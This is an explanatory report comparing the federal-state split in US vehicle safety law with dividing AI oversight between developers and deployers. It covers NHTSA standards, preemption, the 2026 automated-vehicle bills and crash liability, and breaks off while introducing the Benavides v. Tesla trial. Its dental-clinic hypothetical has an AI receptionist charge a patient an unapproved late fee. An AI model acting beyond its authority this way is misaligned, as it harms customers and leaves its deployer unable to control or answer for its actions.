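# Dividing oversight of AI between the model's developer and its deployer: lessons from vehicle law

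## How vehicle law separates the car from the driving

American law treats cars and driving separately. Design rules govern how manufacturers build vehicles and how those vehicles must perform. The main ones are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, writes and enforces. Operation rules govern how people use vehicles, including who may drive, how fast, and with what insurance. The states write nearly all of these. After a crash, courts decide whether the driver, the manufacturer, or both should pay. This arrangement took its present form in 1966, but the rules on operation are much older.

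### State licensing and traffic law

The states began by regulating the driver. In 1903, Massachusetts and Missouri became the first to require a driver's license, though neither required a test, according to Elizabeth Nix's *When was the first U.S. driver's license issued?* (2016). Rhode Island added an exam in 1908. Other states followed slowly. The table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997) dates California's first license law to 1913, New York's to 1924 and Illinois's to 1939. It dates Missouri's first driver examination to 1952, 49 years after the state's first licenses. Every state has required a license since 1954 and an examination since 1959, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Statistics 2004*.

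Licensing was one part of a larger code. Maryland's motor vehicle law of 1910 was already comprehensive. Owners had to register their cars with a state commissioner and display a numbered plate, for a fee of $6 to $18 depending on horsepower. Drivers needed a $2 operator's license, which the state could revoke for cause. Other sections covered speed, signals, rules of the road, accidents, arrests and fines.

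In July 1910 John Hendrick drove from an office in Washington, D.C., into Prince George's County without a Maryland registration, and a justice of the peace fined him $15. Hendrick argued, among other things, that Maryland was regulating travel between states, which was the business of Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Hendrick v. Maryland* (1915). The Court held that road safety fell within the police power, a state's general authority to protect the health and safety of its people, and that a state could register cars and license drivers "in the absence of national legislation covering the subject". States therefore have this authority only for as long as Congress leaves it to them.

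Congress left vehicle registration and driver licensing to the states. Harry Truman had tried and failed as a senator to pass federal legislation on both, and in 1946, as president, he told a safety conference that Congress had not been ready to interfere with what it saw as state prerogatives. Richard Weingroff recounts this in *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2003), a history for the Federal Highway Administration. He writes that the accepted wisdom of those years was that highway safety was a state responsibility, that drivers could learn or be persuaded to drive safely, and that the car industry should set its own rules.

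### The two acts of 1966

As road deaths kept rising, President Lyndon Johnson signed two laws on September 9, 1966. In his *Remarks at the Signing* (1966, LBJ Library), Johnson put the previous year's death toll at 50,000 and said one law would produce safer cars while the other would "achieve safer driving" through state programs.

The law on cars was the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*. The House passed its version by 371 votes to none, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst note in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) that the act brought the car industry under federal safety regulation for the first time. As Congress enacted it, the act required each standard to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and use objective terms. The Secretary of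 Commerce was first responsible for writing the standards, and NHTSA later took over.

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet every applicable standard, and can sell them without prior federal approval. NHTSA tests a sample afterwards and can require a recall if a vehicle fails a standard or has a safety defect. Congress added the recall power "almost as an afterthought", in the words of Mashaw and Harfst. Recalls became NHTSA's main activity by the mid-1980s, after the agency lost six of the ten court cases over its standards in its first decade.

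The Highway Safety Act left the states in charge of regulating driving but gave the federal government influence over it. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), Congress called for a uniform highway safety program and let states spend federal funds on licensing, inspection and registration.

Two provisions of the Safety Act set the extent of the federal role. The first is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Where a federal standard is in force, a state may not keep a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. The second is a savings clause, which preserves certain state laws or lawsuits despite preemption. Under it, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law", the judge-made law under which most crash victims sue. They usually sue for negligence, which is a failure to take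 reasonable care, or under product liability, which makes a maker or seller liable for harm caused by a defective product. A driver who ran a red light would ordinarily face a negligence claim, while a manufacturer whose brakes failed would face a product liability claim.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), a guidance document, lists federal and state duties side by side. The table below follows those lists and adds the courts.

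| Matter | Who handles it | What the work consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Design standards | NHTSA | Writing standards for new vehicles and equipment; enforcing manufacturers' compliance |
| Recalls | NHTSA | Investigating defects and failures to meet standards; overseeing repairs nationwide |
| Driver licensing | States | Testing drivers; issuing, suspending and revoking licenses |
| Traffic law | States | Enacting and enforcing the rules of the road |
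| Inspection | States that choose to do it | Checking vehicles already in use |
| Insurance | States | Setting insurance requirements for vehicles on the road |
| Compensation | Courts, mostly under state law | Deciding negligence and product liability claims |

The separation has always had exceptions. A separate federal agency regulates interstate trucking companies and their drivers, and the 1966 act also required the Secretary to write standards for used vehicles, which are otherwise left to the states.

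### Reasons for the division

Cars sell in one national market, so a manufacturer facing fifty state design codes would have to build to the strictest of them or build several versions of each model. NHTSA still relied on this argument in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), which aimed to let companies develop one fleet of automated vehicles instead of "50 different versions". The Eno Center for Transportation, in *A Primer on Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and AVs*, connects national standards to the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce, which spares each state from negotiating trade terms with the other forty-nine.

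A dispute in Pennsylvania shows the trouble a second layer of design review can cause. The state required manufacturers of lights, reflectors and other vehicle equipment to get its approval before sale, even though they also had to certify the same equipment under federal law. Its lawyers argued that the extra check helped a federal agency that could not test everything. In *Truck Safety Equipment Institute v. Kane* (1976), the federal District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania rejected that argument because a state that could refuse a properly certified product would in effect be applying a second standard. The court held that federal enforcement displaced the state's until the first sale to a consumer, since manufacturing and distribution were national in scale. States could inspect and enforce after that sale because local authorities were well suited to regulating equipment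 in consumers' hands.

Driving, by contrast, affects the roads and people of a particular place. In the Hendrick case, the Supreme Court gave weight to Maryland's expense in building and maintaining improved roads, the wear cars caused to those roads, and the danger cars posed to people in the state. Enforcement is also local, since it requires an officer at the roadside and a court nearby.

Expertise is the third reason people give, and probably the weakest. Writing a brake standard requires engineers and test facilities, which the 1966 act funded at the federal level, while licensing drivers requires examiners spread across a state. But the states also had experience with design. Pennsylvania's code already required taillights, stoplights and reflectors, in some cases identically to the federal standards, and the state unsuccessfully cited its experience in the *Kane* case. Some of today's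 difference in expertise must have resulted from the division rather than caused it.

### The human driver

This separation assumes that a human drives the car. Operation rules work by acting on that person. A state can test a driver before issuing a license and take the license away later. It can fine a driver, as Maryland fined Hendrick, or send one to jail. An injured pedestrian can sue the driver. These tools depend on a driver who wants to keep a license, stay out of jail and avoid losing money.

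Design rules also depend on the driver, though less obviously. NHTSA could regulate only the vehicle because the driver was responsible for what it did in traffic. The agency's standards also assume that a human is physically present to drive, with rules for equipment such as rearview mirrors and steering columns. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the standards as still designed primarily around human-driven vehicles.

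According to Mashaw and Harfst, the reformers of 1966 assumed that motorists' misbehavior was intractable and crashes unavoidable, so government should make manufacturers build cars that protected people in a crash. Later evidence on the causes of crashes fits their view of drivers. In a federal survey published in 2008, investigators could attribute only 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4 percent, to the condition of the vehicle, chiefly its tires and brakes. Driver error and road conditions accounted for about 95 percent. Because most of the causes lay outside the vehicle, car regulators had little reason to concern themselves with drivers' decisions.

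### Levels of automation

Automation takes the driver away by degrees. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and has six levels:

- **Level 0:** the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- **Level 1:** the vehicle helps with part of the task, for example by keeping a set distance from the car ahead.
- **Level 2:** the vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates, while the human watches the road and supervises.
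- **Level 3:** the vehicle drives and watches the road in limited conditions, but the human must take over when it signals.
- **Level 4:** the vehicle drives itself within set conditions and needs no human to take over.
- **Level 5:** the vehicle drives itself anywhere a human could.

The most important step in law is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the human to the machine. At Level 2, partial automation, the human is still legally the driver. From Level 3 upward, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, at least within set conditions. In 2016, NHTSA recommended that states treat the human as the driver at Levels 1 and 2, and suggested that they might deem the system the driver at Levels 3 to 5. Level 3 fits this scheme poorly because the same policy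 still called for a licensed human ready to take back control. The human cannot leave the task altogether until Level 4.

The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that a few passenger cars offered Level 3 features and that Level 4 taxis were carrying passengers in cities including Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. No Level 5 vehicle was on sale.

In a Level 4 taxi, the company that built the driving system has in effect supplied the driver along with the car. Brian Browne (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, wrote that such vehicles "shatter the schism" between federal and state safety rules, because they unite the manufacturer with the task of driving. The State of Utah's page *State And Federal Laws, Regulations And Policy* asks how a state should test and license a computer that operates a car, and whether authority over the "driver" moves to Washington if that computer is part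 of the manufactured vehicle. In its 2016 policy, NHTSA expected its oversight of equipment to grow to resemble the "licensing" of a non-human driver, but it also maintained that federal and state responsibilities "should remain largely unchanged".

### The same division in AI

Artificial intelligence has a similar division between the product and its use, but it involves more parties. An AI model is the trained set of numerical parameters that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a product or service built around one or more models, including its interface, instructions, tools and safeguards. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little or no human approval of each step. A developer builds a model or a system, and a deployer puts a system to use, though laws differ on whether a consumer counts as a deployer.

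Suppose a dental clinic, the deployer, buys an AI receptionist. One company, the model developer, trained the language model inside it. Another company, the system developer, added instructions, a telephone line and access to the clinic's calendar and card payments. A patient calls to move an appointment, and the AI receptionist cancels the old slot, books a new one and charges the patient's card a late fee that the clinic would have waived. Nobody at the three businesses approved the charge.

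If the receptionist were human, the clinic would know whom to train, correct or dismiss, much as a state knows whose license to suspend. Duties on AI developers resemble rules on vehicle design, and duties on deployers resemble rules on vehicle operation. Some American proposals would also follow vehicle law in giving the first to the federal government and the second to the states. But the division in vehicle law developed around human drivers, who made the decisions on the road. When an AI agent makes decisions alone, a similar division might leave no one answerable for some of them, such as the late fee.

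## Who writes the safety rules for a vehicle that drives itself

No federal standard sets how well an automated vehicle must drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates a driverless taxi's brakes, lamps and seat belts, and it can order a recall if the taxi proves dangerous, but the taxi doesn't have to pass a federal driving test before it goes on the road. Most states have written their own rules. In 2026 members of Congress proposed two bills that would override some of those rules, and NHTSA announced plans for a federal test of how well automated vehicles drive.

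### How NHTSA makes and enforces a standard

NHTSA writes a standard in stages. It may start with an advance notice, in which it asks the public whether and how to regulate something. It then publishes a proposed rule, takes comments on the wording and issues a final rule.

A safety standard has to set a result that a manufacturer can measure. The 1966 act requires standards to be stated in objective terms, and courts strictly enforce that requirement, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Most standards therefore contain specific figures. The standard for brakes on light vehicles, for example, sets stopping distances, so a manufacturer can run the test, measure the distance and certify the car itself.

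A manufacturer whose vehicle cannot meet a standard may ask NHTSA for an exemption. Vehicles without steering wheels or pedals often need one. The main exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and NHTSA must generally find that the exempted vehicles are at least as safe as compliant ones and that the exemption serves the public interest. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in September 2025 for relief from parts of eight standards, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). *Green Lights and Red Flags*, by the lawyer Kara Fischer (2026), reports that NHTSA granted the request in July 2026 for two years. Tesla deployed its Cybercab taxis in Austin without going through this process, and by September NHTSA was investigating the deployment, according to the journalist Karl Bode.

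NHTSA can also act where it has no standard. It learns of possible defects from owners, police and manufacturers. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes in which automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. An investigation generally takes 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. If NHTSA finds a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must notify owners and pay for the repair. For driving software, the repair can be an over-the-air update.

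The way an automated vehicle drives can itself be a defect. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, whose automated cars had crashed in Texas. According to Covington, NHTSA was concerned with how the system changed lanes and how it responded to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead and to stationary objects partly blocking that lane. No federal standard specifies how Avride's system should do any of this. Two months later NHTSA wrote to developers that driverless vehicles were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. The agency set no performance standard in the letter, but it threatened enforcement against companies that failed to fix the problem.

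Recalls let NHTSA respond to failures that nobody foresaw. But they usually come after something has gone wrong, and recalling one company's software does not establish how well another company's must drive.

### When a state rule must match the federal one

The 1966 act's preemption provision, now 49 U.S.C. § 30103(b), requires a state standard to be identical to any federal standard in effect for "the same aspect of performance" of a vehicle or its equipment. If no federal standard covers that aspect, the provision does not stop a state from writing its own, although a court might still find that the state standard conflicts with federal law on other grounds.

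If a state required cars to have larger outside mirrors than the federal standard on rear visibility does, the federal standard would override the state's requirement because it is in effect and covers the same aspect of performance.

Driverless cars could change that answer, because removing federal requirements might give states more power over design. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, argued in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a vehicle no human will drive does not need mirrors. If NHTSA replaced the mirror requirement with another test of rear visibility, a state still could not require mirrors. If it exempted driverless cars instead, a state could argue that no federal standard was in effect for them and write its own mirror rule.

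A state rule requiring a licensed human in the driver's seat would probably survive section 30103(b), because no federal standard covers who must be in a car and states have traditionally decided who may operate one. Some states do prohibit vehicles from operating without a driver behind the wheel. Such a rule can affect design more than any mirror requirement, because it excludes vehicles built without a driver's seat. But preemption under section 30103(b) depends on what the federal standard covers, not on how much the state rule costs manufacturers.

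A minimum standard of driving skill for software is harder to classify. If a state required each automated driving system to show, on a test course, that it would brake for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, the rule would be about both design and operation. It would be about design because the manufacturer installed the software and engineers can test how it responds. It would also be about operation, since yielding to pedestrians is a duty under traffic law and part of what an examiner looks for in a new driver. When humans drove, the manufacturer supplied the brakes and the driver decided when to use them, but now the manufacturer supplies both the brakes and the software that controls them.

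NHTSA still tries to separate rules for a vehicle's equipment from rules for how it drives. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will drive, while keeping the same stopping distances. It wrote that whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment is "an independent question" about the driving system's performance. No federal standard currently covers that performance, so section 30103(b) does not preempt the state's pedestrian test. If NHTSA adopted its own pedestrian test, the state's would have to match it, even if the state regarded its test as a kind of driver's exam.

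The dental clinic's AI receptionist presents a similar difficulty. A test of when the receptionist may charge a late fee would be a test of both the developer's product and the clinic's treatment of its patients.

### The federal record and the state permits

According to the Congressional Research Service, NHTSA had completed one rule on automated driving by March 2026 and had ten others unfinished. The completed rule, from 2022, adapted the standards that protect occupants in a crash to vehicles with automated driving systems, but it did not cover how those vehicles drive. In 2020 NHTSA had asked for comments on a framework that would "objectively define, assess, and manage" driving performance, and more than five years later it was still analyzing them.

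Since then, most activity has concerned equipment. In March, NHTSA proposed exempting vehicles without manual controls from the standards on windshield wipers and defrosters. In April, it proposed moving the tire information label from the "driver's side" to the left side. At the end of October, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported a further proposal to allow special identification lights and remove unnecessary manual controls.

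In June, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, the one proposed program that would have examined driving more broadly. Under the Biden administration's proposal, companies could have volunteered to have NHTSA evaluate their automated vehicles. NHTSA cited comments from industry that few companies would join and from safety advocates that a voluntary program was too weak.

Three of the four guidance documents on automated vehicles that the federal government issued between 2016 and 2020 contained recommendations for state regulation. The 2017 document urged states not to turn its voluntary advice to manufacturers into law, so that NHTSA alone would regulate design and performance. But because the guidance was not a federal standard, it could not displace state law.

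By February 2026, 43 states had enacted legislation on automated vehicles. The laws differ on whether companies may carry paying customers or only test, whether a backup driver must be aboard, and how companies get permission. States are still adding to them. Texas had a new law on automated vehicle safety by June 2026, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, August 2026) described public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks moved from testing to deployment.

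California has one of the most developed permit systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs authority from the state's Public Utilities Commission. An applicant for a deployment permit must have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent and describe the conditions in which its vehicles can drive. It must also certify that the vehicles meet federal standards or have an exemption, and that their design enables them to obey California's traffic laws. The department can suspend or revoke the permit if it finds the vehicles unsafe.

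California's permit does for a company much of what a license does for a human driver. But it also resembles Pennsylvania's approval requirement for vehicle lights and reflectors, which a federal court struck down in *Kane*. California has a better argument than Pennsylvania had, because its permit controls the use of vehicles on its roads, while Pennsylvania's requirement controlled their sale, and because no federal standard covers the driving that California examines. A federal driving standard would remove the second reason.

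### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Congress has tried before to settle who regulates automated driving. The first SELF DRIVE Act passed the U.S. House in 2017 but stalled in the Senate, and a second version, introduced in 2021, also failed. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) in the House on February 5, 2026.

The bill would require a manufacturer to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system or a vehicle equipped with one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer would have to support its own conclusion that the system will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The manufacturer would describe the system's hardware and software, the conditions in which it can drive, the hazards engineers analyzed and the criteria they used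 to decide that it performed well enough.

The manufacturer would also have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies. These include recognizing the limits of the conditions the system was built for, responding to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and coming to a safe stop when the trip cannot continue. Another is complying with state and local traffic law, so a city that changed a turning rule would change what a manufacturer has to show under a federal design rule.

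NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to write the safety case requirement into a federal standard. It could ask to see a safety case, but a manufacturer would not need the agency's approval before selling. Sidley points out that the competencies use words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient", while the 1966 act requires standards in objective terms. NHTSA could specify what topics a safety case must address, but it might have trouble proving in court that a manufacturer's argument was inadequate.

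The table below sets out the bill's effect on state law.

| State law | Effect of H.R. 7390 |
|---|---|
| Bans on making, selling or introducing an automated vehicle whose manufacturer has developed a safety case | Displaces |
| Requirements that manufacturers report serious crashes to the state | Displaces, but gives state agencies access to a federal database |
| Rules identical to the federal requirements on safety cases and crash data | Keeps |
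| Traffic law, vehicle registration, inspection, insurance and congestion management | Keeps |
| General consumer protection law and environmental law | Keeps |
| Rules on sales, repair and service by dealers, manufacturers and distributors | Keeps |
| Liability under common law | Keeps |
| Driver licensing | Does not mention |
| Permits to operate on public roads | Leaves unclear |

The powers that the bill leaves to states closely match their traditional role, except that driver licensing is missing from the list. States could still license drivers, because the bill would displace only bans on making, selling or introducing vehicles and requirements to report crashes. But a state would have no clause protecting licenses to cite if it wanted to defend its permit as a license for a software driver.

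The most important uncertainty is how the bill would affect state permits. Robotaxi companies generally keep their vehicles and sell rides, so a state that refuses a permit does not block the sale of a vehicle. A company would have to argue that the refusal partly prohibits "introducing" the vehicle into interstate commerce. Sidley expects the bill to override much existing state regulation, but thinks states might still be able to regulate vehicles already in use, including by revoking operating licenses. Courts would have to examine each state's law separately.

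### The BUILD America 250 Act

The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, deals with trucks and leaves more to the states. It would renew federal highway funding for five years. Its automation provisions cover commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds and those that carry many passengers or hazardous materials, so most robotaxis are not covered.

The bill would also require a safety case. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, the manufacturer would have to argue that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, it would have to argue only that the risk is not unreasonable, with no comparison to a human driver.

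The bill would preempt state rules case by case. An existing law, 49 U.S.C. 31141, lets the Department of Transportation review state commercial vehicle safety rules that are stricter than federal regulations or add to them. The department can override such a rule if it has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal regulation or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The bill would make clear that this procedure covers automated trucks. A trucking company could not ask a court to strike down a state rule under section 31141 until the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the agency that regulates interstate trucking, had made a decision on it.

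That agency has seldom used the power. The most prominent case was in 2018, when it overrode California's rules on meal and rest breaks for truck drivers. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, partly by deferring to the agency's reading of the law, which courts no longer have to do. Sidley concludes that states would keep considerable freedom to restrict automated trucks.

The truck bill regulates more of a vehicle's operation than the SELF DRIVE Act does. It would require a human aboard automated school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials, and a commercial license for anyone who drives or assists a truck remotely. The federal government already regulates interstate truck drivers, so this is a smaller change than it seems.

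### The dispute over preemption

The 2017 SELF DRIVE Act would have displaced state rules on the "performance" of automated vehicles unless they matched a federal standard. Governors and state highway officials objected to this broader preemption. Once software does the driving, performance could include stopping at a red light, and they worried that the preemption would extend to their traffic laws. The 2026 version addresses this objection by listing traffic law among the state powers it preserves.

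The new version raises a different objection. A state would lose its power to ban a vehicle once the manufacturer had developed a safety case, even if nobody in government had read it. In ordinary preemption, a state rule gives way to a federal standard that NHTSA has written and can test vehicles against, but here it would give way to the manufacturer's own argument that its vehicle is safe. NHTSA could still demand the document or order a recall, but by then the vehicle would already be on the state's roads.

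Industry and the federal government reply that differing state rules hold back a technology that companies want to deploy nationally. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has sought a move toward a single national standard, and his department has called state laws a "harmful patchwork", according to the AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. In July 2026 Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot program that would preempt state law. Guthrie (2026) reports in *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations* that the American Trucking Associations also supported another bill to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across the states.

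The argument is strongest for trucks. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, runs them between Fort Worth and Phoenix, through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. If any of those states required a human driver, it would defeat the purpose of the trip. A robotaxi that stays within Los Angeles does not have this problem, although its developer would still have to satisfy different regulators to use the same software in Austin. It is therefore odd that the truck bill has the narrower preemption.

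Neither bill had become law by the end of July 2026. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee had approved BUILD America on May 22, but the bill needed to pass the full House and the Senate. The SELF DRIVE Act had gone before a House subcommittee and was still pending. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the highway bill because the existing highway law was due to expire on September 30.

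### NHTSA's plan to test driving

NHTSA may change the division without waiting for Congress. In July 2026 Morrison told a reporter that the agency would define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and devise tests to measure them. He hoped to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He said the standards would be objective, so that a manufacturer could "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complied. Claims Journal linked the plan to a series of failures, including Waymo cars that drove through construction zones at speed and others that did not stop for school buses.

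According to the federal regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA expects to need objective, practicable and repeatable tests, and to identify measures that predict and track the safety outcomes of each competency. The agenda scheduled an advance notice for October 2026. On July 30 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE International to support the work.

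The department promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in September NHTSA was still developing the advance notice, which would have to be followed by a proposed rule and a final rule. NHTSA may be able to borrow from a technical regulation on automated driving that a United Nations working party approved in June with American support, though the regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA adopts it.

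Writing the tests will be difficult. Stopping distance is a single number, but a vehicle's response to a school bus depends on the road, the weather, the other traffic and the children. If NHTSA fixes those details to make a test repeatable, a developer can tune its software to that test. If it leaves them open, two laboratories may reach different results and a court may find that the standard is not objective.

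The department maintains that none of this changes the division of authority. Its September strategy leaves licensing, registration and traffic enforcement with the states and describes the federal and state roles as "increasingly complementary". For instance, a traffic violation by an automated vehicle might also be evidence of a safety defect, so a state police officer's report could lead to a federal recall.

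Section 30103(b) makes that reassurance doubtful. Once a federal competency standard took effect, any state standard for the same aspect of performance would have to be identical, even if Congress passed neither bill. The effect on states would depend largely on how broadly courts defined an aspect of performance. For example, in April 2026 an automated car drove into floodwater in Texas. If NHTSA's tests covered school buses and construction zones but not floods, Texas could still require its own flood test if courts treated each skill as a separate aspect, but not if they treated driving competence as a single aspect.

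## How crash liability is divided between driver and manufacturer

After a crash, a driver is liable for harm caused by careless driving, and a manufacturer for harm caused by a defect in the car. Partial automation makes these causes harder to separate, because the car steers and brakes while a human, who is still legally the driver, has to watch the road. In a 2025 case over a crash in a partially automated Tesla, a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla.

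### Claims against each party

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to prove that the driver's carelessness caused the injury. The driver's insurer usually pays, up to the policy's limit. That limit can be far below the cost of a serious injury, and in 2019 Florida did not require most drivers to carry insurance for injuries they caused to others. A badly injured person therefore has good reason to look for a second defendant.

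A product liability claim against the manufacturer usually alleges one of three faults:

- **Manufacturing defect:** one car differs from its intended design, for example because it left the factory with a cracked brake line.
- **Design defect:** every car of that model has the problem, such as a fuel tank placed where a rear-end collision will rupture it.
- **Failure to warn:** the manufacturer did not tell users about a danger they would not have recognized.

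Many of these claims rest on strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Liability depends on the product's condition when it reached the market, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that defends free enterprise, explains in a court brief supporting Tesla.

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which also supports Tesla. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Florida juries must judge a design by the technology available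 when the manufacturer built the product, so they must compare a 2019 car with what was possible in 2019.

Foreseeable use includes some bad driving. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision pushed a Chevrolet Corvair's steering column into the driver's head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design cars for collisions. A federal appeals court disagreed, because manufacturers know many of their cars will crash. Manufacturers therefore had some responsibility for the results of drivers' mistakes long before cars could steer themselves.

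### Comparative fault

When several parties contribute to a crash, most states use comparative fault. The jury sets the total damages and assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. Suppose a passenger suffers $1 million in damages, and the jury assigns 80 percent to a driver who ran a red light and 20 percent to a manufacturer whose airbag failed. The driver's share is $800,000 and the manufacturer's is $200,000. If the passenger was partly to blame, the court subtracts the passenger's share from the damages, and many states award nothing to someone who bears most of the fault.

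States differ on what happens when the driver cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the passenger could collect the whole $1 million from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover $800,000 from the driver. Under several liability, the manufacturer owes only $200,000, and the passenger loses the other $800,000 if the driver has no money. Florida generally uses several liability. It also lets a jury assign a percentage of fault to someone who is not a defendant in the trial, such as a driver who has already settled.

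The percentages can look more exact than they are. A driver's share reflects how careless the driver was, but a manufacturer held strictly liable may not have been careless at all. The law has no formula for comparing carelessness with strict liability, so the jury has to use its judgment.

### When a federal standard blocks a lawsuit

Manufacturers sometimes defend against a design claim by pointing out that the car met every federal standard. The 1966 act's savings clause, now 49 U.S.C. § 30103(e), normally defeats that defense, but the U.S. Supreme Court has allowed one kind of exception.

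Alexis Geier, the plaintiff in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. She was wearing her seat belts, but the car had no airbag, and she argued that this made its design defective. The federal standard required passive restraints, such as airbags or automatic seat belts, in only some of each manufacturer's 1987 cars, and Honda had complied with it.

The Court first held that the act's preemption provision did not bar her claim, because the savings clause assumes that some common-law suits will survive. It then held, by five votes to four, that the claim still conflicted with the purpose of the federal standard. The Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of restraints, introduced gradually, partly to learn which devices worked best and partly to avoid a public backlash. A common-law duty to put an airbag in every car would have defeated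 that plan.

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a case that looked similar to *Geier*. Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while wearing a lap belt in a rear aisle seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. Her family argued that Mazda should have installed a lap-and-shoulder belt. The federal standard let manufacturers choose either type for that seat, and the California courts had dismissed the claim because of *Geier*.

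The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It found that preserving the manufacturer's choice was not a significant objective of the standard. The department had thought lap-and-shoulder belts safer but had not required them in those seats, mainly because it doubted that the benefit justified the cost. Many federal safety standards reflect a judgment about cost. If such a judgment alone could block a lawsuit, the savings clause would have little effect.

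Both manufacturers had picked an option the government allowed. Honda won because regulators wanted manufacturers to choose different options, while Mazda lost because regulators had merely declined to require the safer one. The exception currently matters little for partial automation because no federal standard covers how well such a system drives or how closely it must monitor the driver. It could matter more if NHTSA adopts a driving standard that deliberately leaves developers a choice of methods.

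### The crash in Key Largo

Judge Beth Bloom listed the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. It limited the car to 45 miles per hour on roads like the one McGee was using, which had two lanes and few lights. McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62. About a minute before the crash, a visual alert warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

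According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it as the car approached a T-intersection. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut off with a visual alert. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

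McGee told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later testified that watching for stop signs was his job even with Autopilot on, and that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

When a driver repeatedly failed to respond to warnings to pay attention, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but the driver could restore it by putting the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months and often restored Autopilot this way. He had already received one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access to Autopilot.

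### The arguments in *Benavides v. Tesla*

McGee settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum, leaving Tesla as the only defendant. Judge Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial, according to the case summary by Midpage (2025). The jury heard the claims of defective design and failure to warn.

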